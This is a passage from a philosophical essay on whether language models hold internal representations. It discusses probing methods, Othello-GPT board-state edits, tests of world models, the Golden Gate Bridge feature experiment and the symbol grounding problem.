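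This is a better objection to representation in language models than "it's just weights", because someone who makes it can accept that the states have causes and effects and still ask what content adds. A defender can answer that content becomes useful when many different causes lead to many different effects. A state that tracks whether a subject is singular might respond to thousands of different nouns and influence the choice between "is" and "are", "waves" and "wave", or "itself" and "themselves". These cases have the subject's number in common, and an explanation that never mentioned it would have to list them one by one. Ramsey could reply that a state with many causes and effects is still a relay, and that the shorter explanation helps only the people giving it.

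Frances Egan's view lies partly between the two. She holds that a computational theory identifies a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. A filter in the visual system could compute the same function if it were part of the auditory system and processed sound. On her view, the claim that the filter represents edges is a gloss. Theorists add it to explain how the computation helps the animal in its normal surroundings, and the right gloss depends partly on what they want to explain.

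Egan developed the view that content partly reflects the interests of the people studying a system to explain human perception, so a critic who applies it to language models hasn't found a difference between models and people. Theorists also can't choose any gloss they like, since "edge" has to fit what causes the filter's output and how the rest of the visual system uses that output.

### Turning the conditions into experiments

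Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these philosophical ideas into tests for neural networks. She proposed three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use this information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, and theorists can specify them in different ways.

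For example, researchers might hypothesize that a model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. To test whether its activations carry this information, they record the activations at one layer for many sentences and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the subject's number from them. They then test the probe on new sentences.

The probe's errors also give a minimum for how much information is there. If Z is the subject's number and h is the activations, the information they share is

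I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the number beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know the activations. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains. Suppose that half the subjects are singular, so that H(Z) is 1 bit, and that the probe's error on new sentences is 0.2 bits. The activations then carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

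To test whether the model uses the information about number, researchers erase it and leave everything else as it was. If the model relied on that information, it should now give the singular and plural verb forms similar probabilities. To test for misrepresentation, researchers check whether the probe reads the wrong number in sentences that the model gets wrong. They then change the activations so that the probe reads the right number, and see whether the model's answer improves.

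The table shows what success might look like. All the figures are invented, and the remaining probability goes to other words.

| Beginning of the sentence | Activations | Probe: chance of "plural" | Model: "is" | Model: "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets … | unchanged | 3% | 90% | 5% |
| The key to the cabinets … | number erased | 50% | 48% | 47% |
| The label on the bottles … | unchanged | 94% | 12% | 83% |
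| The label on the bottles … | set to singular | 4% | 87% | 8% |

In the sentence about the key, the model chooses the correct verb until someone erases the subject's grammatical number from its internal state. In the sentence about the label, it chooses the wrong verb, apparently because it has treated the subject as plural. If the probe had indicated "singular" there and the model had still preferred "are", the fault would probably lie in how the later layers used the information.

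The kind of change in the model's output matters as well as its size. A referee of Harding's paper pointed out that if erasing information about number made the model switch from "is" to "was", its answer might get worse, but this wouldn't show that the model had been using that information, since both verbs are singular.

It is difficult to erase one piece of information from a model's internal state without damaging others. In "The man with the children … at us", an intervention might also damage the model's information about which noun is the subject. The model would then give "waves" and "wave" similar probabilities for a different reason. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same readings before and after the intervention. Experimenters can also compare the intervention's effect with that of a random change of the same size.

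Researchers do not know how the later layers read the activations, so they use probes as stand-ins for those layers. In one common method, they train a linear probe to predict a property from the activations, remove the information the probe relied on, and repeat this on what is left until linear probes fail. Even then, a non-linear probe can sometimes recover the property, and the model may be able to as well.

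### Wrong by whose standard?

The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects that shared information doesn't explain how a state could be wrong. A model that has learned to predict text may be succeeding at that task when a researcher says that it misrepresents something. If people often write "the label on the bottles are", giving "are" a high probability may be a good prediction even though it is ungrammatical.

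The output and the internal state need different standards. "Are" might be a good guess about what people write, but if the state's function is to track the subject's number, the state is still wrong about this subject. The experiment doesn't establish that the state has this function. Millière and Buckner accept this, and treat the test for misrepresentation as evidence only once a separate theory specifies what the state is supposed to track. They think training could supply such a function for grammar, because a model that keeps track of the subject predicts verbs better.

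Harding sets the standard by stipulating a task, so a state's content is relative to that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general. If a state represents grammatical number for the task of choosing verbs, researchers would need separate tests to show that it does so for another task. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representing nor misrepresenting explains success or failure by itself.

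### Why decoding alone proves little

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results, and outputs "plural" if the total is positive and "singular" if it is negative. We can picture each sentence as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The probe divides this space with a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

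In 1965 Thomas Cover published a theorem about how many ways a hyperplane can divide a set of points. Suppose there are N points in d dimensions, in general position, which here means that no hyperplane through the origin contains d of them. There are 2^N ways to label the points "singular" or "plural". The number of labellings that some hyperplane through the origin can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)],

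where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from n. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry back to a proof by Steiner in 1826. Two dimensions are enough to see the pattern.

| Points | Possible labellings | Labellings a line can separate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 |

When N is no larger than d, a hyperplane can separate the points under every labelling. The probe has at least as many adjustable numbers as examples, so we can choose those numbers to give each example any total we want. When N is 2d, a hyperplane can separate the points under exactly half the labellings, because the bracket contains the first half of a symmetrical row of binomial coefficients.

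Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations and a researcher trains a linear probe on 4,000 sentences whose activation vectors are in general position. Some probe will fit the labels perfectly, even if she assigned them by tossing a coin. With 8,192 sentences, a probe can still perfectly fit half of all possible labellings. With 9,000, that share falls to about one in 10^17, by the approximation in the lecture note *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

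A perfect score on the 4,000 training sentences is therefore no evidence that the activations carry information about number, so researchers also test the probe on sentences they kept out of training. A probe fitted to coin tosses will get only about half of those right.

Testing a probe on held-out sentences doesn't rule out memorisation, because the same words also appear in the training sentences. A probe for parts of speech could identify the word "table" from its vector, label it a noun because it was one in training, and do well on new sentences without reading any grammar from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success might come from such memorising. They created a control task by giving each word a random label from the 45 grammatical tags used in the real task and keeping that label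 wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task, which used random labels, giving a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe with a hidden layer was about as accurate on the real task, at 97.3 per cent, but scored 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its success was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the linear probe's selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points.

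Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but thought the control task was too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorising each word's label is the best possible solution. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which reflects both how accurately the property can be extracted and how much effort that takes.

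Researchers still use control tasks, but they fit the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would lead to success. Earlier states worked more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

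Even a selective probe can pick up the wrong property. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They may have detected something like "simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia", which often correlates with truth.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. But high selectivity wouldn't show that the model uses the property. Millière and Buckner made this point in 2024 with the example of throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond wouldn't represent the word.

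### What a list of operations leaves out

In the small network that computed exclusive or, the unit h2 is 1 only when both inputs are on. If the inputs come from sensors on two doors, h2 carries information about whether both doors are open. If they come from two light switches, it carries information about whether both switches are on. The weights and calculations are the same in both cases, so they can't determine whether h2 is about the doors or the switches.

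People chose the connections, but the unit would keep tracking the doors even if everyone forgot what it was for. What it tracks depends on the wires, and a list of the network's operations doesn't include them.

Many ordinary properties depend on how a thing is related to other things. Davidson observed that a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. A doctor could describe every cell of the burned skin without mentioning the sun, and the patient would still have sunburn. Dretske, Millikan and Shea all hold that a state's content depends on relations of this kind, such as what causes the state, what the system does with it and why it came to do so. A list of a model's additions and multiplications leaves out most of these relations, so the absence of meaning from the list is no evidence that the model's states lack meaning. Defenders of representation can't rely on the list either, because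 a neat pattern among the model's vectors may not be about anything in the world.

The critic can reply that one of these, use, does follow from the arithmetic. As with Putnam's rock, a record of a single run wouldn't be enough to show it, but the full set of weights and formulas would. Working on paper, a clerk who knew no English could erase the information about grammatical number, recompute the later layers, and see how the probabilities of "is" and "are" changed.

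The clerk would know that changing those activations affects the choice between two tokens, but to know that they carry information about the subject's number, she would also need to know which sentences have singular subjects. Harding writes that researchers can tell "a complete low-level story" about what a network computes and still learn very little about how it handles higher-level properties. With enough text to study, the clerk might work out some English grammar. But she couldn't tell from the weights whether they came from training or from a random-number generator. On Millikan's theory, that difference decides whether the states have functions.

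The reply is right about use, but it doesn't help the objection. Some philosophers hold that a state's role within a system is enough to give it content. If they are correct, the arithmetic alone could show that a model has representations. Other theories treat use as one of several requirements. On those theories, the critic has found that the arithmetic meets one requirement, but she can't tell from the weights alone whether the others are met.

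## Evidence for learned representations in trained networks

Harding's tests are hard to run on ordinary text because nobody can list everything that the next word of a story depends on. In a board game, the position determines which moves are legal, and a short program can work out the position from the moves played so far. Some of the most detailed evidence about what networks represent therefore comes from a small transformer trained on Othello games.

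### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network they called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves such as C5, C6. The network started from random weights and had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. Nothing in its training data showed the board or indicated that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from 20 million randomly generated legal games, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

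The first version's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training set. The network's error rate on games with that opening was still only 0.02 per cent. This rules out memorised games as the explanation, but the network could still have memorised what tends to happen in one part of the board.

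They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations, and tested them on positions not used in training. Always guessing "empty" would give an error rate of 47 per cent. The table gives each network's lowest error rate across the layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
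| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network did much better than guessing because a square is occupied if its token appears in the list, and random weights preserve some of that information. The evidence for learned representations is therefore the difference between the trained and untrained networks, which is large only for the non-linear probe.

### Changing one square

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations. With the probe's weights fixed, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer. In one example, when they edited only one layer, the next layer restored the original disc, presumably because it could still use unedited activations from earlier moves.

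An early position shows what a successful edit has to do. Li and colleagues' notation uses letters for rows and numbers for columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which turns D5 black. An experimenter could then edit the activations so that D5 reads as white.

| State of D5 | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Black, as in the real game | C4, C6, E6 |
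| White, after the edit | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

Changing the disc on D5 affects four other squares, making C6 illegal and the other three legal. No sequence of legal moves leads to the edited board, so the network can't have learned which moves are legal there from a game that reached it.

Li and colleagues tried 1,000 edits that produced reachable boards and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. For each edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the reachable boards and 2.59 for the unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

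The result for unreachable boards is the paper's best evidence. A list of correlations between past moves and next moves could not predict moves from a position that no game produces. The network behaved as though it combined the states of separate squares according to the rules. A sceptic could still worry that the non-linear probe and elaborate editing procedure produced part of this result, since flexible enough mappings can match almost any algorithm to a network.

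### "Mine" and "yours"

Much of this worry disappeared the following year. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe could read the board from the same network when trained to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. This probe was 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for a linear probe trained on black, white and empty. Always guessing the most common state of each square at each stage of the game would have scored 61.8 per cent.

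Linear probes failed to recover the colours because of the exclusive-or problem again. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. Suppose m is 1 when the disc is mine and t is 1 when Black is to move. The disc is black for (1, 1) and (0, 0), and white for (1, 0) and (0, 1). No single weighted sum of m and t can separate the two colours. The non-linear probe computed the colour from whose disc it was and whose turn it was.

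Nanda and colleagues also simplified the edits. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added one vector, multiplied by a chosen number, to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 with no edit. Adding an "empty" vector to remove a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, against 2.73. Such a simple edit can do little computation itself, so its success must come mostly from how the network's later layers respond to the added vector.

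The network apparently uses both its internal board and shortcuts to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's own scores ranked the legal moves highest. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes ranked highest at a layer before the full board could be read, and this became more common towards the end. By then there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut might be enough. Yet editing the internal board in late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average.

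### Many small rules

In 2024, researchers who studied Othello-GPT's individual neurons found that it seems to reconstruct the board from many local rules. It can't update the board after each move, as a person following a game from its list of moves would, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

In a network trained on Othello, one neuron in an early layer responds when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the activations for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This update is reasonable because a disc played at the edge often captures the line below it. It is sometimes wrong, but neurons in later layers usually correct it. The rule applies only to those squares, so another column needs its own neurons, although the rules of Othello are the same everywhere on the board.

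Neurons in later layers detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and the researchers found neurons in three layers that detected about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. When they switched off pattern neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the matching move fell by an average of 1.5 per cent. Their best guess was that the network uses a collection of independent rules of thumb, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a more compact method.

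A "bag of heuristics" is compatible with an internal model of the board, though people sometimes present the two as alternatives. The local rules all contribute to a running estimate of who owns D4, and the later neurons respond to that estimate whichever rules produced it. The finding does undermine the stronger claim that Othello-GPT has learned the rules of the game in the general form a person would use to state them. The modular-addition network, by contrast, used one method for every pair of numbers.

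### Good directions from a bad map

A high rate of legal predictions can greatly exaggerate how much a network has learned about a situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that gives each column a probability of one in seven, whatever has happened so far, has no information about the board. Yet if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the program's predictions are legal for more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

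One proposed test uses longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, and a continuation is legal in only one of them, the network should accept it only after the sequence that leads to that position.

The researchers' main test used directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, written as sequences of turns between a starting point and a destination on a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained some transformers only on shortest routes, some on routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and some on random wandering.

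| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Same situation treated alike | Distinguishing continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first network produced the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys, and by the older measures all three networks seem to have learned the city. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, even the third network treated them differently half the time. Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street map implied by its directions, and had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To test whether occasional errors explained this, they introduced random errors into correct directions at the same rate.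 The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

They also forced detours by replacing some of each network's turns with the legal turn the network had ranked lowest. For the network trained under varying traffic, replacing 1 per cent of the turns cut the share of valid routes from 96 to 64 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent cut it to 4 per cent. The network trained on random routes still completed about half its routes when three-quarters of the turns were replaced.

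These tests are a little unfair to networks trained only on shortest routes, which never saw a driver take a legal but pointless turn. That objection doesn't apply to the network trained on random routes. Its results show that a network can carry accurate information about the current location without a consistent map of how the places connect. Vafa and colleagues did not edit the location in the activations, so the networks may also make little use of the information the probe reads.

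Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well and played almost perfect games despite detours, which supports the original claim about Othello. The version trained on championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that led to the same board. Critics who cite this paper against Othello-GPT are therefore right only about the championship version, and the most successful edits were on the version trained on random games.

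Large language models also gave mixed results. In puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat, GPT-4 got every answer right when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both sets in only about a fifth of cases. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a general-purpose model can also answer correctly without consistently tracking which arrangements are possible.

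### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing the force that kept it in orbit. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns about that force. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it accurately predicted the planets' paths even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. If the network had already learned Newton's mechanics, those examples should have been enough for it to predict the force correctly.

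The model predicted gravitational force poorly. The equations fitted to its predictions did not resemble Newton's law, and they differed for each set of solar systems.

The researchers tested Othello networks in a similar way. They randomly gave each board position a label of 0 or 1, trained the network on a few labelled games, and looked at how it labelled others. They measured how often two games ending on the same board received the same label, and how often two games ending on different boards received different labels. Both scores are necessary because a network that labelled everything 0 would score 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second. The networks tended to group games by which moves were legal next, treating different boards alike when they allowed the same moves.

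This result can be consistent with the editing experiments, because the two kinds of test measure different things. Editing an activation tests how the network's present weights use it. Further training changes the weights and tests which new tasks the network learns easily. A network could use the squares of the board to compute its list of legal moves, yet learn a new task more easily from the list than from the squares. The orbit experiment is stronger evidence that a representation is absent, because nothing in it suggests that the network used forces at any stage. Its training task never required them, since Kepler's laws predict orbits without forces.

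Yuan and Søgaard (2025) are more confident about Othello. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and very similar features in all seven. This makes it unlikely that the board representation is specific to one design. But the similarity is evidence that the networks carry information about the board, and the case that they use it still depends on the edits.

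### Grammar, places and a bridge

Othello-GPT was trained only on sequences of Othello moves, so researchers could compare its internal state with the actual board position. Language models are trained on text about many subjects, and researchers can seldom check a whole internal state against a known answer, so they look for representations of individual properties instead.

Grammar gives one of the clearest results. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Millière and Buckner also mention models trained only on text in which subjects stood next to their verbs. These models still chose the right verb form when many words separated the two, which matching the verb to the nearest noun would not explain.

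Kim reports that Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found linear representations of geographical coordinates and historical time in Llama-2 models, and that intervening on the relevant neurons had systematic effects. For a place name, one weighted sum of the model's activations, called a linear probe, gives roughly the place's latitude and another gives its longitude. The result made a strong impression because the models were trained only on text. But text contains a good deal of information about distance and date, since writers mention nearby towns together and describe events alongside others of the same period. These probes can't show whether a model stores places as positions or as associations that correlate with positions.

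The best-known edit of a commercial model involved the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic searched the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each pattern of activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Researchers call these directions "features" and try to work out what each one responds to. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes three tests of a feature that seemed to be about the bridge.

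Templeton and colleagues first checked that the feature responded to the bridge in different forms. It responded to mentions in several languages, to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF" and to photographs. They then checked that it wasn't just a feature for bridges or famous landmarks. It responded weakly to some similar things, but its strongest responses came only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. Finally, they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and talked to the model. When asked about its physical form, Claude ordinarily answered that it was an AI and didn't have one. With the feature turned up, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables.

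Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum shows that it can affect what the model writes in a way that fits its label. The result is cruder than the Othello edit because this level is far outside the model's normal range, and a direction that only made words about the bridge more probable might have had a similar effect. Turning the feature off would be more informative. If the model then failed to name the orange bridge in San Francisco but could still name the one in Brooklyn, that would be much stronger evidence that it ordinarily relies on the feature to identify the Golden Gate Bridge.

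Other features are harder to explain as responses to particular words. Beckmann and Queloz describe one, found by Tarng and colleagues (2025), that responds to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in the smiley ":)", and to lines of code that draw an eye. A person would recognise an eye in each of these inputs, even though they share no spelling. However, the model could also have learned the connection from text that discusses smileys and drawing code.

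### Patterns that untrained networks also have

Finding a meaningful pattern inside a network is weaker evidence of learning if a network with random weights has it too. Li and colleagues plotted their probes' weights as one point per square and joined the points for neighbouring squares. The points formed a recognisable board for the trained networks and a jumbled, but not completely random, one for the untrained network. Someone who saw only the untrained network's plot might have concluded that the network had begun to learn the board's geometry.

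Sutter and colleagues' experiments with Pythia are a more extreme case, since their flexible maps matched a grammatical algorithm perfectly to untrained language models. Repeating an analysis on an untrained network is therefore one of the most useful controls. The Manhattan networks pass it, because the probe found the right intersection at least 91 per cent of the time after training but only 10 per cent before.

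A probe of a trained network may detect a different property from the one it was meant to find. The probes for truth that Levinstein and Herrmann examined did worse than chance on negated sentences. If a probe correctly labels 90 per cent of simple statements such as "Paris is in France" but ignores the word "not", it will give "Paris is not in France" the same label, and will be right on only 10 per cent of the negations. A probe that labelled sentences at random would get about half of them right. Scores far below half suggest that the probes were detecting some other property of the sentences, which negation left unchanged.

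Both kinds of failure show that accuracy on one set of sentences is poor evidence that language models represent truth, though neither rules out such a representation. They also show that the best test cases are those in which truth and its likely substitutes do not occur together.

### Do different models arrive at the same picture?

Huh and colleagues (2024) reported that models of images and models of text organise their activations in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and better. They suggested that all of these models are approaching a shared statistical picture of reality, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Kim also cites Edamadaka and colleagues (2025), who found similar convergence among models of small molecules, inorganic materials and proteins, although these models often had no training data in common.

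Researchers can measure how similar two models' representations are by comparing neighbours. They give the models 1,000 matched items, such as photographs and their captions. For each item, they list the ten others with the most similar activations in each model and count how many appear on both lists. Two unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of these neighbours by chance.

Other measures compare the overall arrangement of the items, and for these it is harder to know what score chance would produce. Gröger and colleagues (2026) estimated it by shuffling the items, so that a photograph no longer went with its own caption, and measuring the similarity again. According to Kim, they found that the size of the networks can distort the standard scores. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but the similarity between neighbours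 remained. Image and text models seem to place the same things close together, but there is much less reason to think that they are converging on a single overall arrangement.

Kim also points out that all these studies compare models with one another, not with the world. He infers a match with the world because he thinks it is the only thing such different models have in common. This inference is too quick, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they choose what to photograph much as they choose what to write about. Engineers also train most of these models with similar methods. The similarities between models may reflect human habits of description as well as the structure of the things described. The comparison also doesn't show that any model uses the arrangement it shares with the others.

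### Cappelen and Dever against looking inside

Cappelen and Dever defend the idea of AI minds, but they mostly don't welcome this research. Under the heading "Why Mechanistic Interpretability Can't Help Us Discover Mental States of LLMs", they argue that finding an internal representation with these methods is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state.

Cappelen and Dever argue that a speaker can follow a rule without representing it in the processes that normally produce her speech. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains a complete set of grammatical rules in a "Chomsky module". When she talks, she mostly relies on shortcuts, such as recalling an old sentence and swapping a few words, and the module only occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. Someone who examined her brain while she spoke would find the shortcuts and miss the rules, but Cappelen and Dever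 think she is still following the rules. They then replace the module with a linguist who corrects her, or with the habits of her community. A language model might likewise be reasoning by a logical rule that no probe could find in its activations.

Cappelen and Dever argue that resemblance isn't sufficient for representation, using the example of a network that recognises animals. Researchers find an image that makes one neuron respond strongly, notice that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network detects dogs partly by detecting snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers supplied the word "snout". Cappelen and Dever compare this to discovering that a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina becomes active whenever someone thinks about Aristotle, which wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina. They also ask why a neuron's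 strongest response should indicate what it represents. That question applies to the Golden Gate Bridge feature too, since the test of whether it was specific to the bridge relied on its strongest responses.

A label proves nothing by itself, as proponents of the objection say, but it can be tested if it implies predictions. If a direction in Othello-GPT's activations means that D5 belongs to the player about to move, then adding that direction should make the model treat certain other squares as legal moves and one as illegal. Which squares change should depend on the rest of the board. The label passes this test over many positions. The label "Argentina" for a pattern of neurons in someone's brain would fail such a test, because it describes the pattern's shape and not what the pattern does. If someone reshaped the pattern to look like Brazil, nobody would expect the person's thoughts to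 change in a way related to Brazil.

Beckmann and Queloz's account of representation supports this reply, although they developed it for other purposes. Like Harding, they count a feature as a representation only if the model uses it and it can be wrong. A labelled visualisation of a feature establishes neither, but an edit to the feature that has the predicted effect is strong evidence that the model uses it.

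Cappelen and Dever could correctly answer that these requirements come from philosophical theories of content and not from the tools. They also allow that the results might support conclusions about content when combined with further philosophical argument. They disagree less with researchers who supply that argument than their heading suggests.

The argument from the Chomsky module is convincing about rules but less convincing about whether any internal state represents anything. If an Othello network's predictions depend on who owns square D5, then something in its activations must vary with who owns D5, because earlier moves can affect the output only through the activations. No linguist or community outside the network can supply that information while it is running. A given probe may still miss the state, however. Li and colleagues' linear probes missed the board because they were trained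 to detect black and white, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the state is absent.

### Information, use and error

The results differ in which of the three conditions for representation they meet.

| Result | Carries information | Network uses it | Can be in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board squares in Othello-GPT | Yes | Yes, edits change the legal moves as predicted | Yes for errors created by an edit |
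| Location in the Manhattan networks | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Force in the orbit network | No good evidence | No good evidence | Not shown |
| Grammatical number | Yes | Yes, erasing it harms agreement | Not shown by erasure |
| Place and time in Llama-2 | Yes | Some evidence from changed neurons | Not shown |
| Golden Gate Bridge feature | Yes | Partly, from extreme amplification | Only when forced |
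| Truth probes that fail on negations | Of something, but probably not truth | Not shown | Not shown |
| Similarity between models | Indirect evidence | Not shown | Not shown |

Only the board squares do well in every column, though their last entry depends on an assumption. When an experimenter edits the activations for D5 to read as "mine" in a game where the disc is the opponent's, the network predicts moves that are illegal in the real game. Calling the edited state false assumes, as with grammatical number, that training has given the state the function of tracking D5.

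Errors the model makes on its own would be better evidence than planted ones. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games predicted illegal moves about 5 per cent of the time. Researchers could apply Harding's test for misrepresentation to those positions by checking whether the probe decoded a relevant square incorrectly and whether correcting the model's representation of that square also corrected the move.

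## Whether the representations are about the world or only about text

A critic can accept the evidence from Othello-GPT and still doubt that any state in a language model is about the world. One of the best-supported representations in language models, of whether a subject is singular or plural, concerns grammar, which is a feature of text. Perhaps everything that a language model represents is of this kind:

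1. An internal state can only be about things that the system has had some contact with.
2. A language model has had contact only with text.
3. Therefore its internal states are, at most, about text.

This objection is stronger than the "just weights" objection because it doesn't depend on the arithmetic and is compatible with researchers' findings from probes and edits.

Paris lies about 7 degrees north and 10 degrees west of Rome. Suppose developers train a model only on text, and researchers can read those two figures from its activations, much as Gurnee and Tegmark read the coordinates of places from Llama-2. Suppose too that when the researchers edit the activations to put Paris south-east of Rome, the model gives the wrong direction for a flight between the two cities. The activations then carry information that the model uses, but they could be about the cities themselves or only about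 the words "Paris" and "Rome" and the words that occur near them.

Whether a representation is about the world or only about text matters when the text is wrong. If most writers had mistakenly put Paris south of Rome, the model would learn to put it there too. Its representation would be correct if it is about what people write, but incorrect if it is about the cities.

### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

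In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything without people to interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem, where "grounding" is whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the thing it is about. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of someone who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which each entry leads only to more Chinese characters.

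1. A learner with only the dictionary can connect its symbols only to other symbols.
2. A symbol has a meaning of its own only if something connects it, directly or through other symbols, to what it is about.
3. Therefore the learner can't get meaning from the dictionary.
4. A classical AI program also has only symbols and rules for relating them.
5. Therefore the program's symbols have no meaning of their own.

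Harnad, writing about programs whose symbols and rules people had chosen, thought the problem was solvable. He suggested tying the symbols to representations of how things look, which neural networks might learn from sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem also arises for language models, which use vectors instead of symbols. Related words have similar vectors, but a vector's position still only relates it to other vectors.

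They also reject Harnad's solution. Tying the word "football" to a stored image of a football connects one representation to another, but doesn't explain what makes the image about footballs. They make the same complaint about links to definitions, to databases and to what other speakers take a word to mean, all of which researchers sometimes call "grounding". The problem concerns the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, which they call referential grounding.

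### The robot and the octopus

An obvious remedy is to give the computer a body. Searle considered this "robot reply" in his 1980 article:

1. The symbols in the Chinese Room lack meaning because nothing connects them to the things they are about.
2. A computer that received pictures from a camera and moved a robot's arms and legs would have such connections.
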